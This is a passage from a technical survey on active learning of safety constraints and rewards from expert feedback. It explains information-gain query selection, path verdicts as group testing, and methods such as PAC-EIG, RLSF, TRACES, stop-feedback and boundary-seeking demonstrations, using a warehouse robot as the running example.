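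B is still the better question. If wrong answers are equally likely for every state and in both directions, they lower all the scores without changing the order. But some states may be harder to judge than others, and A becomes the better question once the error rate for B passes about one in eight. For example, if the floor markings around B are worn, the expert might get B wrong 30% of the time, which would reduce the gain from B to 0.119 bits.

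The table gives the gain in bits for each question under four assumptions about the expert.

| Question | No errors | 10% errors | 30% errors about B, 10% elsewhere | 30% false "allowed", no false "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.881 | 0.456 | 0.456 | 0.383 |
| B | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.119 | 0.493 |
| C | 0.881 | 0.456 | 0.456 | 0.477 |

Vote entropy would rank B first in every column. Answer entropy would also rank B first in the third column, because an unreliable answer about B is as hard to predict as a reliable one. A learner that ranked questions by answer entropy would ask about B, then ask about B again whatever the expert said. Houlsby and colleagues describe the same fault in maximum entropy sampling, which leaves out the second term of the formula. Omitting that term does no harm when the noise is the same for every query, but otherwise the learner can keep returning to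 the inputs with the noisiest answers.

The last column shows what happens when the expert overlooks 30% of forbidden cells but never forbids an allowed one. A and C have the same vote entropy, and exactly one of them is forbidden in the warehouse, but C is clearly the better question. A is probably forbidden, so the expert is more likely to make this mistake when asked about A.

All these scores depend on the error rates the learner assumes. A robot that assumed a 10% error rate everywhere, when the real rate for B was 30%, would ask about B first and expect more than four times the information it would really get.

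### Several questions at once

An expert may prefer to answer ten questions in one sitting rather than one a day for ten days. A simple way to choose a batch is to score every question separately and take the top ten. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that this is common practice with BALD, although BALD was meant to choose one question at a time, with an update after each answer. Updating a large neural network after every answer takes too long.

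The highest-scoring questions may all provide the same information. If the expert never errs, asking about A or C alone yields 0.881 bits, and the two scores add up to 1.763. But the robot can infer the answer about C from the answer about A, so asking about both still yields only 0.881 bits. Asking about A and B yields 1.846 bits, which is all of the robot's uncertainty, because each of the four pairs of answers fits exactly one hypothesis.

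Applying the same formula to the batch as a whole solves this problem. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025) gives the score as the joint entropy of all the answers minus their average joint entropy once the model is known. Because the score does not assume that the answers are independent, it penalises overlap between questions. The computation grows quickly with batch size, since ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers.

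Overlapping questions can be useful when the expert makes mistakes. If the expert errs 10% of the time, independently on each question, A and C together yield 0.650 bits, compared with 0.456 for A alone, because the second answer helps check the first. A and B are still the better pair, at 0.974 bits. But if the error rate for B rises to 30%, A and B yield only 0.571 bits, and A and C become the better pair.

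### One step or several

A learner that chooses its queries as a batch cannot use the early answers to choose the later queries. Rainforth and colleagues report that choosing each experiment after seeing the last result usually works better than fixing all of them in advance. Most learners therefore take the query with the highest gain, update the posterior and choose again. The gains from successive answers add up to the total reduction in uncertainty. In the warehouse, asking B first yields 1 bit and A then yields 0.846 on average, while asking A first yields 0.881 and B then yields 0.965, so both orders total 1.846 bits.

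Choosing questions one step at a time can miss the best sequence, because it ignores how one question can make later ones more informative. The best full plan would account for every possible answer at every stage. Houlsby and colleagues note that finding such a plan is NP-hard in general, meaning no efficient method is known, but they cite proofs that the one-step rule can come close to it.

Choosing queries by expected information gain can also fail badly when the learner scores too narrow a target. Suppose a robot needs to know whether dock D is forbidden, and nobody on shift can answer directly. A worker at the dock can report whether its floor marking is red or blue, and a supervisor knows which colour means "keep out". If each fact is equally likely to go either way, neither answer alone changes the 50% chance that D is forbidden, but together they settle it. A one-step learner that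 scores only information about D gives both questions a score of zero and may ask neither. If it also counts information about the marking's colour and what the colours mean, each question scores one bit.

### Estimating the gain

The warehouse has few enough hypotheses and answers to calculate expected information gain exactly. With a sample of N hypotheses, a learner can estimate it by averaging their predictions for each answer to a yes-or-no question. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues prove in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) that when an answer can take only finitely many values, the mean squared error of this kind of estimate is proportional to 1/N, the ordinary rate for random sampling. Small samples still give scores that are slightly too low on average. For a reliable answer about A, ten sampled hypotheses give an average estimate of 0.80 bits, while the exact value is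 0.881.

The calculation is harder if the expert's answer is a demonstration. With five actions and ten steps there are almost ten million possible sequences of actions, so the learner has to simulate a few of them. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the steps for a learner that is uncertain about the expert's reward and can choose where a demonstration begins:

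1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, simulate trajectories that an expert with that reward would produce from the chosen starting state.
3. For each trajectory, take the log of its probability under the reward that generated it, and subtract the log of its average probability under all the sampled rewards.
4. Average these differences, and repeat the process for every other starting state.

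Constraint hypotheses could replace the reward functions without any other change. This method is called nested Monte Carlo because the average in the third step is inside the average in the fourth. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains that the inner average is an unbiased estimate, but applying a nonlinear function such as the logarithm to it creates a bias. Simulating more trajectories does not remove this bias. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) explains that the size of the inner sample controls the bias and the size of the outer sample controls the variance.

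Estimating expected information gain accurately takes a lot of computation. According to *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018), the estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M and its variance in proportion to 1/N, where M is the inner sample size and N is the outer sample size. The computation grows with N × M, so halving the typical error takes about eight times as much computation, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

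There are several ways to reduce the cost or the bias:

- The learner can use one set of hypotheses for both averages, as in the steps above. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* reports that this greatly reduces the number of expensive model evaluations and adds very little bias. It does impose a ceiling, because each trajectory's average includes the reward that generated it. With 100 sampled rewards, no estimate can exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits.
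- The learner can spend its simulations where they matter. Bajgar and colleagues treat each simulated trajectory as a noisy reading of the gain from its starting state, and simulate next from the state that could most plausibly have the highest gain. Plain nested sampling needed about twice the budget to do as well.
- Rainforth and colleagues describe a 2022 method that removes the bias completely. It adds a randomly chosen correction, which compares an inner sample with the two halves of the same sample.

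A bias that is the same for every query does not affect which one the learner picks. Bias is more likely to affect the choice when the candidates differ in kind, such as a yes-or-no question and a long demonstration.

### Heuristics that stop learning

Most experiments on choosing queries for sequential tasks have dealt with rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner infers the expert's reward from demonstrations and uses it to produce its own policy, called the apprentice policy. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) constructed cases in which three earlier rules for choosing queries go wrong.

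A 2023 rule that asks for demonstrations from states where the expert's next action is hardest to predict fails worst. One of the test grids contains a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. All five actions there have the same result, so the simulated expert picks among them at random, and the entropy of the action is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the highest possible. The rule chose the jail every time, and the demonstrations gave no useful information. The information-gain formula scores the jail zero because every hypothesis predicts the same random behaviour there, so the second term cancels the first.

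A 2009 rule instead selects states where the learner is most uncertain about the expert's action probabilities. Suppose the learner knows that one action in a state earns 1 and the other earns either 5 or 7. The learner knows which action is better but not the exact probabilities of the expert's choices, and the rule scores this state at 1 bit. It scores a state where the learner does not know which action is better at only 0.86 bits, so it selects the less useful query. Watching the expert in the first state would reveal little about the reward, because the expert almost always takes the better action whether it earns 5 or 7.

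The third rule, ActiveVaR (2018), selects the state from which the apprentice might lose the most. This state can come before the one where an answer would help most. For example, the apprentice might have to guess between +2 and −2 in a first state, then between +10 and −10 in a second. ActiveVaR selects the first state because the possible loss from there includes the loss in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9 and each state equally likely as a starting point, an answer about the first state reduces the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, while an answer about the second reduces it to 1. ActiveVaR still did well in most of the experiments, and Bajgar and colleagues consider it a strong option.

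### Aiming for a good policy

Bajgar and colleagues propose two criteria based on information gain. Reward-EIG selects the demonstration expected to reveal the most about the reward. PAC-EIG counts only information that the apprentice needs to act well. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the apprentice's *regret*, the value it loses compared with the best policy, is below a tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

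Choosing queries for their expected information about total regret can miss questions whose answers would improve the policy. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and of two other actions one earns 50 and the other loses 100, but the apprentice does not know which is which. It sensibly takes the safe action, so its regret is known to be exactly 50. A question about this state would therefore score zero, even though the answer would let the apprentice choose the action that earns 50.

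PAC-EIG avoids this by comparing the apprentice's action with each alternative separately. Let Q\*(s, a) be the long-run value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. For every state and alternative action, the learner considers

max{0, Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, apprentice's action)}

and labels the apprentice's action "correct" if this is zero, "approximately correct" if it is positive but below ε(1 − γ), and "not correct" otherwise. The factor 1 − γ ensures that small losses at every step add up to no more than ε in total. The score of a query is the expected information gain about these labels. In the example, the learner does not know which alternative would be better, so the query now has a positive score.

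This criterion comes with a guarantee. If no policy yet meets the PAC condition, there must be a state where the apprentice has some chance of being right and some chance of being badly wrong. The expert would act differently in the two cases, so watching the expert there yields at least a fixed amount of information. The initial uncertainty about the labels is finite, so the learner must eventually reach the condition. For |S| states, |A| actions and an expert whose choices become more consistent as β increases, the expected number of queries is at most

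4 ln(3) |A|³ (|A| − 1)⁴ |S|² / (δ (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²).

For a grid of 100 cells with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and both ε and δ set to 0.1, the bound is about nine trillion queries. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that it is tight. It is useful because it shows that the learner cannot get stuck forever, as it can with the jail, and that the number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the problem. It was also the first such guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning with an expert who makes mistakes.

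In practice, far fewer queries were enough. Each experiment used 16 random seeds and a simulated expert. In the grid with the jail, both information-gain criteria found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. In a 10-by-10 grid with only two possible starting cells, the best method was a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the apprentice expects to visit. It reached zero regret, and met the PAC condition for ε = δ = 0.1, within 50 single-state queries. Reward-EIG, ActiveVaR and the unweighted PAC-EIG all lagged behind, so the advantage came from the weighting, which directed queries towards the relevant part of the grid.

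In an 8-by-8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, Reward-EIG, PAC-EIG and ActiveVaR performed about equally well. Almost any state might matter there, so mostly the same queries were useful for learning the reward and for learning a good policy. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes the related point that BALD can reduce uncertainty about a classifier's parameters without improving the predictions its user needs.

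### Larger problems and a choice of environments

These criteria need a posterior over long-run action values, which takes much longer to compute than the scores. On the 10-by-10 grid, drawing posterior samples took about five minutes per query, and scoring the candidates took negligible time. Sampling on this scale is not practical for tasks with many continuous variables.

The variational method QVIRL, published in August 2026, avoids the sampling, and with Reward-EIG it chose queries on small grids almost as well as the sampler did. Bajgar and colleagues also tried it on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft whose state has eight variables. The learner began with one expert trajectory, then chose each query from 100 candidate states and received ten steps of expert flying in return. Over ten runs, both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR did much better than choosing states at random. Active querying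 can therefore work at this scale, but random choice was the only comparison, so we can't tell from this test how close it comes to the best possible.

QVIRL also has to assume how consistently the expert acts. In a separate test with 30 seeds and up to 15 demonstrations that the learner had not chosen, Bajgar and colleagues found it better to slightly underestimate the expert's consistency than to overestimate it. The same assumption sets the noise term in the information-gain formula, so overestimating consistency also means overestimating how much information each demonstration will provide.

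A learner may be able to choose the environment as well as the starting state. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose among environments that share a reward but respond differently to actions. After trying each environment once, the learner requests demonstrations in whichever one offers the most new information. They prove that its worst-case loss across the environments then falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n demonstrations, regardless of the number of environments. In tests with 100 random mazes, a version without the initial round did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. Choosing among environments brought no advantage when they all revealed the same information.

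This learner often picked mazes that had no solution because every goal was blocked. The expert wandered at random in them, just as in the jail, but here the wandering was informative because it ruled out hypotheses that predicted the expert would prefer certain ordinary cells.

### From rewards to constraints

The information-gain formula applies to constraints unchanged, because it requires only a posterior and a model of how the expert answers. PAC-EIG would need little adaptation. Each hypothesis in BICRL, the Bayesian constraint sampler, includes a penalty for entering forbidden states. Subtracting the penalty from the known reward gives an ordinary reward function, and the convergence bound holds for any prior over reward functions. A learner could therefore compute PAC-EIG from a BICRL posterior, although Bajgar and colleagues did not test this.

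The guarantee would be too weak for a hard constraint because it limits regret, and a policy with low regret may still break a rule occasionally. If the penalty is 10 and a robot enters a forbidden cell on one run in 200, the average penalty is 0.05 per run, which is within a tolerance of 0.1 even though the robot has violated the constraint. The designer could set a much larger penalty, but cannot rely on demonstrations to reveal the right size, because an expert avoids the cell just as reliably at a penalty of 10 as at 100.

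The number of demonstrations needed is unlikely to carry over to learning constraints. In the random grids, every cell had its own reward, so almost any step by the expert revealed something. A constraint affects the expert's behaviour only where breaking it would increase the reward. In the warehouse, another run past A and C would provide no information about B, but asking a reliable expert directly would settle the question about B immediately. Direct questions also have only two answers, so the learner can avoid nested sampling and its bias.

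To learn about B from a demonstration, the robot would have to set a task in which crossing B was worthwhile. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* presents what appears to be the first method of this kind for continuous state spaces. The method chooses start and goal states that lead the expert to give demonstrations informative about the constraint.

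## Asking about trajectories and requesting demonstrations

Questions about a single state are simple to score, but an expert watching a robot cross a warehouse may find it easier to judge the whole trip than to rule on 40 separate positions. A learner can therefore show a trajectory and ask for one verdict on all of it, ask the expert to mark the bad stretches, or request a demonstration between two points it chooses. Each of these can reveal more than a question about a single state, but the learner may struggle to tell which states the answer was about.

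### One verdict on a whole path

Under a hard constraint, a trajectory is safe only if every state on it is allowed. A reliable "safe" answer therefore establishes that all the states on the path are allowed. An "unsafe" answer is much less informative because it establishes only that at least one state is forbidden, not which one or how many.

In the warehouse, a path through B and C is safe only under the hypothesis {A}, which has probability 0.4. The two possible answers are nearly equally likely, so asking about this path yields 0.971 bits. A path through A and B is safe only under {C}, which has probability 0.1, so asking about it yields 0.469 bits. Asking about a path through A and C yields no information, because every remaining hypothesis forbids one of the two.

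No path yields more information than a question about B alone, which yields 1 bit. But starting with the path through B and C slightly lowers the average number of questions. If the expert answers "safe", only {A} is left and the robot stops after one question. If the answer is "unsafe", the robot asks about A. "Forbidden" then identifies {A, B}, while "allowed" leaves {B, C} and {C}, which take a third question to separate. The average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 questions, compared with exactly two when the robot asks only about single cells. The one-step score does not capture this saving because it ignores how many more questions the robot will need after each answer.

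### How long the path should be

Paths become more useful on a large floor where forbidden cells are rare. Suppose each unknown cell is forbidden with probability p, independently of the others. A path through n unknown cells is safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a reliable expert, the information gain is the entropy of the answer, which is highest when both answers are equally likely. The best length therefore satisfies

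(1 − p)ⁿ = 1/2, or n = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − p)).

For p = 0.05 this gives about 13.5 cells. The table shows what happens on either side of that length.

| Unknown cells on the path | Probability that it is safe | Information from one verdict (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.771 |
| 14 | 0.488 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.391 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.052 |

Suppose each cell is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others. When p is 0.05, asking the expert whether a 14-cell path is safe gives, on average, about as much information as three and a half questions about single cells. Asking about a 100-cell path gives less information than asking about one cell, because the path is almost certain to be unsafe. The best path length is about 69 cells when p is 0.01 and three when p is 0.2. Once p passes about 0.38, the robot should ask about one cell at a time.

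An "unsafe" verdict on the 14-cell path raises each cell's probability of being forbidden from 5% to just under 10%, so each one is still probably allowed. To find a forbidden cell, the robot can ask about the first seven cells. If they are safe, there must be a forbidden cell among the other seven. If they are unsafe, there is at least one among the first seven. By continuing to halve the group, the robot can find one forbidden cell in at most four questions after the original verdict, although others may remain on the path.

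Real forbidden zones tend to clump, so a designer who assumed independent cells would make the paths far too short. If the floor consisted of five-cell blocks, each wholly forbidden with probability 0.05 and otherwise wholly allowed, the best path to ask about would cross about 13.5 blocks, or 68 cells. A learner that keeps a sample of constraint hypotheses doesn't need the formula. It can calculate the share of hypotheses under which each candidate path is safe, then choose the path whose share is closest to half.

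### Groups that a robot can test

The US Army faced a similar problem in the 1940s, when it screened conscripts for syphilis. Few of the men were infected, so most individual tests came back negative and revealed little. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed pooling blood from many men and testing the mixture, which founded the field of group testing (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, *Group Testing*, 2019). A negative result clears everyone in the pool, and a positive one means that at least one man is infected. A path through unknown cells corresponds to the pool.

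Aldridge and colleagues point out that this idealised test ignores dilution, since a large amount of healthy blood can hide a small amount of infected blood. An expert watching a long drive may likewise overlook one brief violation, which is a reason to show shorter paths than the formula gives.

A laboratory can mix any samples it likes, whereas a robot can test only cells that lie along a route it can drive. Cheraghchi, Karbasi and colleagues (2010), in *Graph-Constrained Group Testing*, analysed pools whose members must be connected in a graph. To find d defective items among n, with all tests planned in advance, they need a number of tests of the order of

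d² T² log(n/d),

where T is the graph's mixing time, roughly the number of steps before a random walk forgets where it began. On an open, well-connected floor T is small, and the restriction costs little. Long corridors make T large.

Branching layouts can require many more tests. *Unconstraining graph-constrained group testing* (2018) considers a balanced binary tree, in which every junction splits in two, and tests that follow a path without revisiting any point. Even with a single defective item, the number of tests must grow in proportion to n, because covering the tree takes that many paths. In a tree of 1,023 cells, 512 are dead ends and each path reaches at most two of them, so the robot needs at least 256 paths. If a test can instead cover a whole subtree, on the order of log² n tests are enough. A robot that can reverse out of dead ends could run such tests, though the expert would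 have to watch longer drives.

The robot can drive through any number of cells already known to be allowed on its way to the unknown ones without weakening the test. Only the unknown cells count towards the path's length.

### From path labels to forbidden states

To plan a route, a robot needs to know which individual states are forbidden. Working this out from labels on whole trajectories is a *credit assignment* problem. Bayes' rule solves it automatically when there are four hypotheses, but a learner that uses a neural network over continuous states needs an approximation.

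*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents a method called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). It learns constraints rather than rewards, and assumes that the reward and the permitted total cost are known. The robot runs its current policy. An evaluator watches some of the resulting trajectories, divides each one into segments, and labels a segment "unsafe" if it contains any forbidden state. The learner then updates its constraint model and policy, and the cycle repeats.

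The direct way to fit such a model is to estimate, for each state and action, the probability p that the pair is allowed, and to multiply these probabilities over a segment. The product collapses when segments are long. With 1,000 steps at 0.99 each, it is about 0.00004, and Chirra and colleagues found that the training signal then exploded or vanished. They replace the probability that an unsafe segment contains at least one forbidden state,

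1 − Π p,

with the probability that all its states are forbidden,

Π (1 − p).

This makes training easy. Each state takes the label of its segment, and the learner fits an ordinary classifier to the resulting noisy labels. With enough data, the estimate for a state becomes the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments. The learner marks the state as forbidden if this share is below one half.

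If the evaluator is reliable, the learner never marks a forbidden state as allowed, because forbidden states never appear in safe segments. But it marks an allowed state as forbidden if the state appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. For example, a cell at the edge of a forbidden zone might appear in ten unsafe segments and five safe ones. Only a third of those segments are safe, so the learner marks the cell as forbidden, even though a single safe segment is enough to prove that it is allowed. The approximation leaves out this inference to keep training stable.

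Because the errors are all on the cautious side, a policy that meets the cost limit under the learned constraint also meets it under the true one, provided that the feedback covers every state. This caution may reduce the robot's performance. In a simulated task where a car circles a track between two boundaries, RLSF earned an average return of 9.4, while the best run of a method that knew the true costs earned 14.3. Chirra and colleagues improved the return by raising the cost limit to offset the bias. However, the size of the bias is unknown in advance, and raising the limit by more than the bias removes the guarantee.

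Shorter segments reduce the bias, but only single-state labels are certain to eliminate it. In seven of the 11 benchmark environments, Chirra and colleagues gave one label to each whole episode of 500 or 1,000 steps, and about 650 to 4,200 labels were enough. In the other four, the robot touched small obstacles only briefly, and they labelled every state. One of these four required labels for 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, or almost eight million labels. A script generated them from the true costs, because a person could not have provided that many.

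They also used single-state labels in three driving scenarios, because an untrained policy drove so badly that every long segment would have been labeled unsafe. As with the 100-cell path, giving every segment the same label would have provided no information.

### Choosing which trajectories to show

RLSF saves the evaluator's time by showing only trajectories that are *novel*. The learner counts how often each state has received feedback, and it shows a trajectory if enough of its states have a count of zero. Continuous states almost never repeat exactly, so the learner groups similar states by checking which side of several random planes each one falls on. As the policy settles, fewer trajectories are novel, so the learner asks for feedback less often.

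Chirra and colleagues compared this novelty rule with random choice and with choosing the trajectories on which the classifier's predictions had the highest average entropy. They gave each alternative 2,000 queries, either spread evenly over training or concentrated near the start. Entropy did better than random choice, and concentrating queries early did better than spreading them evenly. The novelty rule did better than all of these with about 1,950 queries. These results are averages over three runs. The comparison did not include a committee, which they considered too demanding to train, so it doesn't show whether novelty is better than disagreement.

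The novelty rule may not always resolve the ambiguity. If a cell has appeared only in unsafe segments, each time next to the same forbidden neighbour, it is no longer novel, so the rule does not favour returning to it, even though its own status is still unknown. A committee could disagree about the cell, and the learner could then propose a path that crosses it but avoids the neighbour.

A later method, *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025), chooses queries by uncertainty and drops the assumption that the cost budget is known. The learner gets one label per trajectory, which is "safe" if the total cost stayed within the budget. Under this soft constraint, a "safe" trajectory can contain violations, so the label does not show whether any single state is safe. In the experiments, each violation cost 1 and the budget was 25, so a "safe" trajectory could contain up to 25 violations.

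Their model estimates, after every step, the probability that the trajectory is still safe. It scores each step by dividing the new estimate by the previous one. If the estimates are 0.98, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.29, the third step scores 0.31 and the others score close to 1, so the third accounts for most of the drop. The scores multiply to the final estimate of 0.29, so the learner can train all of them on a single label.

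In the experiments, the blame usually peaked around the point where the total cost reached 25, with smaller peaks at other violations. This pattern is useful for keeping a running total under a limit, but it is a poor guide to which states are forbidden, because the violation that brought the total to the limit was no worse than the first.

Low and Kumar choose which trajectories to have labelled according to the model's uncertainty about a trajectory's safety, relative to the safety estimate itself. Labelling every trajectory instead made no significant difference to the final policies. Their method kept the average cost within budget in all 12 simulated tasks. It used fewer labels than RLSF in six of the eight tasks they compare in detail. For a hopping robot, for example, it used 2,993 labels and RLSF used 6,690. It sometimes earned less reward, and the two methods also assign credit differently,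 so it's unclear from the comparison how much of the reduction in labels came from the choice of trajectories. Both methods still needed thousands of labels, in addition to a labelled data set for pre-training.

### Marking the bad stretches

An expert who can see that a path is unsafe can often point to where it goes wrong. Having that location makes a large difference in the warehouse, as the table shows for an expert who never makes mistakes.

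| Path | One verdict (bits) | Forbidden cells marked (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.971 | 1.846 |
| A and B | 0.469 | 1.846 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.881 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 1.846 |

A verdict on the path through all three cells gives no information, but asking the expert to mark the forbidden cells on that path identifies the true hypothesis with a single query. On the 14-cell path with p = 0.05, marking yields 4 bits, compared with 1 bit for a verdict. Marking also removes the credit assignment problem, as long as the expert can judge each cell separately.

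Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, built a learner around this kind of answer. It infers rewards, and a simulated expert divides each proposed trajectory into good and bad segments. To choose a trajectory, the learner

1. samples reward functions from its posterior,
2. works out the best trajectory under each of them,
3. predicts how the expert would label each step and how much every label would change the posterior, and
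4. shows the trajectory with the highest total, giving less weight to later steps because their predictions depend on earlier ones.

Drawing candidate trajectories from optimal policies keeps them understandable. Choosing each action separately for how much information it provides could make the robot oscillate between two states, which a person would find hard to judge.

On 100 random 8-by-8 grids, an average of two division points was enough to label all eight steps of a trajectory. Cui and Niekum compared the method with an earlier one in which the expert gives the right action in the eight most uncertain states each round. The earlier method learned faster per round, because knowing the best action is more informative than knowing that some action was bad. Critiques led to faster learning per unit of effort, assuming that one division point takes as much work as one demonstrated action,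 but Cui and Niekum did not test that assumption on people.

In this experiment, "bad" meant any action that was not optimal, so a harmless detour would count as bad. A constraint learner would instead have to ask the expert to mark only the stretches that break a rule.

### Learning from a supervisor who stops the robot

A supervisor may step in before anything goes wrong. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, treat each interruption as evidence about the constraint. The difficulty is that a stop comes early, so the state where the robot halts is usually not the forbidden one. They model the probability of a stop in state s, when the robot is following policy π, as

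P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−α × E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)]),

where the sum is the danger that lies ahead, γ sets how far ahead the supervisor looks, and α is how readily the supervisor worries.

With their settings of α = 1 and γ = 0.8, the supervisor stops a robot heading for a single hazard of cost 1 with a probability of 10% at ten steps away, 28% at five steps and 63% at the hazard itself. These chances accumulate, so after a long approach the supervisor will have stopped the robot more than five steps short of the hazard about 73% of the time. A learner that marked the stopping point as forbidden would usually be wrong, but one that uses this model can infer that the hazard lies further along.

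The pseudocode in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023) records every step without a stop as safe. This gives the learner a lot of data without extra work from the supervisor, but it also records unsafe steps as safe when the supervisor looks away.

In a simulation with five hazards, a learner that had 100 interactions with a simulated supervisor collected about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback. Poletti and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers when they would stop a simulated robot in nine videos. For four of the videos, the researchers plotted the volunteers' answers against the model's predictions under four values of γ. In three of those four, at least one value gave a time close to the volunteers' median. This supports the model only mildly, because the best value could differ from video to video.

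With stop-feedback, the supervisor decides when to give feedback, so the learner can choose a question only by choosing where to drive. This makes stop-feedback poorly suited to resolving a particular ambiguity, but it does prevent accidents. A verdict on a completed drive comes too late to do that, so to get one safely, the learner should show the path as a plan or in simulation.

### Choosing the form of the question

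A detailed answer takes more effort than a yes or no, and the extra detail may matter only in some places. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the learner choose both where to ask and what form of feedback to request. The robot can already do its task but initially has no information about harmful side effects, such as breaking a vase, and it learns a penalty for them.

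The learner first groups states with similar features into clusters, for example "vase on carpet" and "vase on hard floor". It then asks about more states from the clusters where earlier answers contradicted its predictions most. In each round it picks one format, such as approving an action, correcting it, ranking two actions or demonstrating a safe one. A format scores higher if the person is more likely to respond to it. It scores lower if it takes more effort or if the learned model still disagreed more with the answers after the format's last use. A bonus for rarely used formats keeps the learner from settling on one too early. Since the states change each round, the learner ends up using different formats in different regions.

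In four simulated domains, the method caused about as much harm as the best alternative, or less. Among single formats, corrections needed the fewest queries, but they require constant supervision. The best order of formats depended on the task. Demonstrating safe actions before giving corrections worked better in a box-pushing task, while the reverse order worked better in the task with vases. Anand and Saisubramanian therefore argue for choosing the format during learning instead of fixing a sequence beforehand. They assume that answers are always accurate and that the learner already knows how much effort each format takes and how likely users are to provide it, which a real deployment would first have to learn from its users.

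### Demonstrations that press against the boundary

A demonstration reveals a constraint only where the constraint affects the expert's route, so the learner has to set the right task. In the warehouse, it could choose a start and a goal on opposite sides of B. An efficient expert who drives straight through shows that B is allowed, and one who takes a detour shows that it is forbidden. This demonstration provides 1 bit, the same as a direct question, but takes more work. Demonstrations are more useful when the forbidden region has a complicated outline, which yes-or-no answers would trace slowly.

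*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, by Qiu, Chiu and Chou, describes how to set such tasks in continuous spaces. It assumes an expert who keeps the path short and smooth. Between two points, that expert travels in a straight line unless something is in the way. Where the path bends and no known rule accounts for it, the path must be touching the unknown boundary, and the direction of the bend shows which way the boundary faces. The learner uses these contact points as follows:

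1. Fit a Gaussian process to the contact points, so that the function is zero on the boundary, positive where states are forbidden and negative where they are allowed.
2. Draw several functions from the Gaussian process. Each one is a complete constraint hypothesis with its own boundary.
3. On each of these boundaries, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal for which the shortest allowed route should press against the boundary at that point.
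5. Collect the demonstrations, extract the new contact points, and return to the first step.

The fourth step uses mostly geometry to choose a start and goal for the expert. If no demonstration has touched one side of a round pillar, for example, the learner takes the uncertain point on that side, moves slightly into the pillar, and draws a line parallel to the surface. It follows the line in both directions until it leaves the pillar, and uses the two exit points as start and goal. The straight route between them would pass through the pillar, so the expert has to go around it and touches the surface close to the uncertain point.

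This fails where the boundary curves inwards, as in a notch. There, the learner needs a line at right angles to the surface instead. Because the boundary's shape isn't known in advance, the learner requests demonstrations of both kinds.

The start and goal must be allowed states, but in most cases the method requires only a 55% estimated probability that a point is safe, and in one of its searches only 30%. The method will therefore sometimes ask an expert to start in a forbidden state. A refusal would provide useful information about that state, but the algorithm has no step for learning from refusals.

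Qiu and colleagues compared the method with random sampling in simulation. They measured the share of sampled positions that the learned constraint classified correctly, using 2,500 positions for a unicycle-like vehicle and 27,000 for a quadcopter.

| Task | Chosen demonstrations | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 0.9996 | 0.9788 |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 1.0 | 0.9912 |
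| Unicycle, third constraint | 0.9956 | 0.9492 |
| Quadcopter | 0.9919 | 0.9423 |

The differences are larger than they look, because most positions are far from any boundary and easy to classify. For the third unicycle constraint, the learner misclassified 127 positions with random sampling and 11 with the chosen demonstrations. Most of the errors with random sampling were near the edges of obstacles, where a robot taking a short route is likely to drive.

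The advantage was smaller for a simpler vehicle in two dimensions. With a rectangular obstacle, the accuracies were 0.9762 and 0.9692. A Gaussian process favours smooth functions, so it may struggle to represent sharp corners however well the learner chooses its tasks. The quadcopter's state has 12 variables, but its constraint depended only on its position in three dimensions. A robot arm was a harder test because its constraint involved all seven joints. Qiu and colleagues report fewer errors for the arm than with random sampling, but they give no accuracy figures because seven dimensions are difficult to sample.

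The method depends on near-optimal demonstrators whose objective the learner knows. In these experiments, an optimiser computed the demonstrations from exactly the objective that the learner assumed. People usually leave some clearance. If a person passes half a metre from the pillar, the learner will place the boundary about half a metre too far out, which makes the robot overcautious. An unnecessary bend could lead the learner to infer a contact point where there is no obstacle. BICRL, the Bayesian sampler, allows for imperfect experts by treating their choices as noisy, and a similar noise model would make this method more suitable for people.

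### Changing the environment

Sometimes no choice of start and goal will bring the expert near the states in doubt, because a better route always exists. The learner may then do better by changing the environment. For instance, closing the usual aisle in a warehouse could make a cell such as B worth crossing.

Villin and colleagues provide a rule for choosing among environments, although their learner infers rewards, not constraints. For each environment P, the learner computes a matrix H_P that describes how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to changes in the reward. It adds up the matrices for the environments it has already used to get H, and gives P the score

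max over v of (vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H v),

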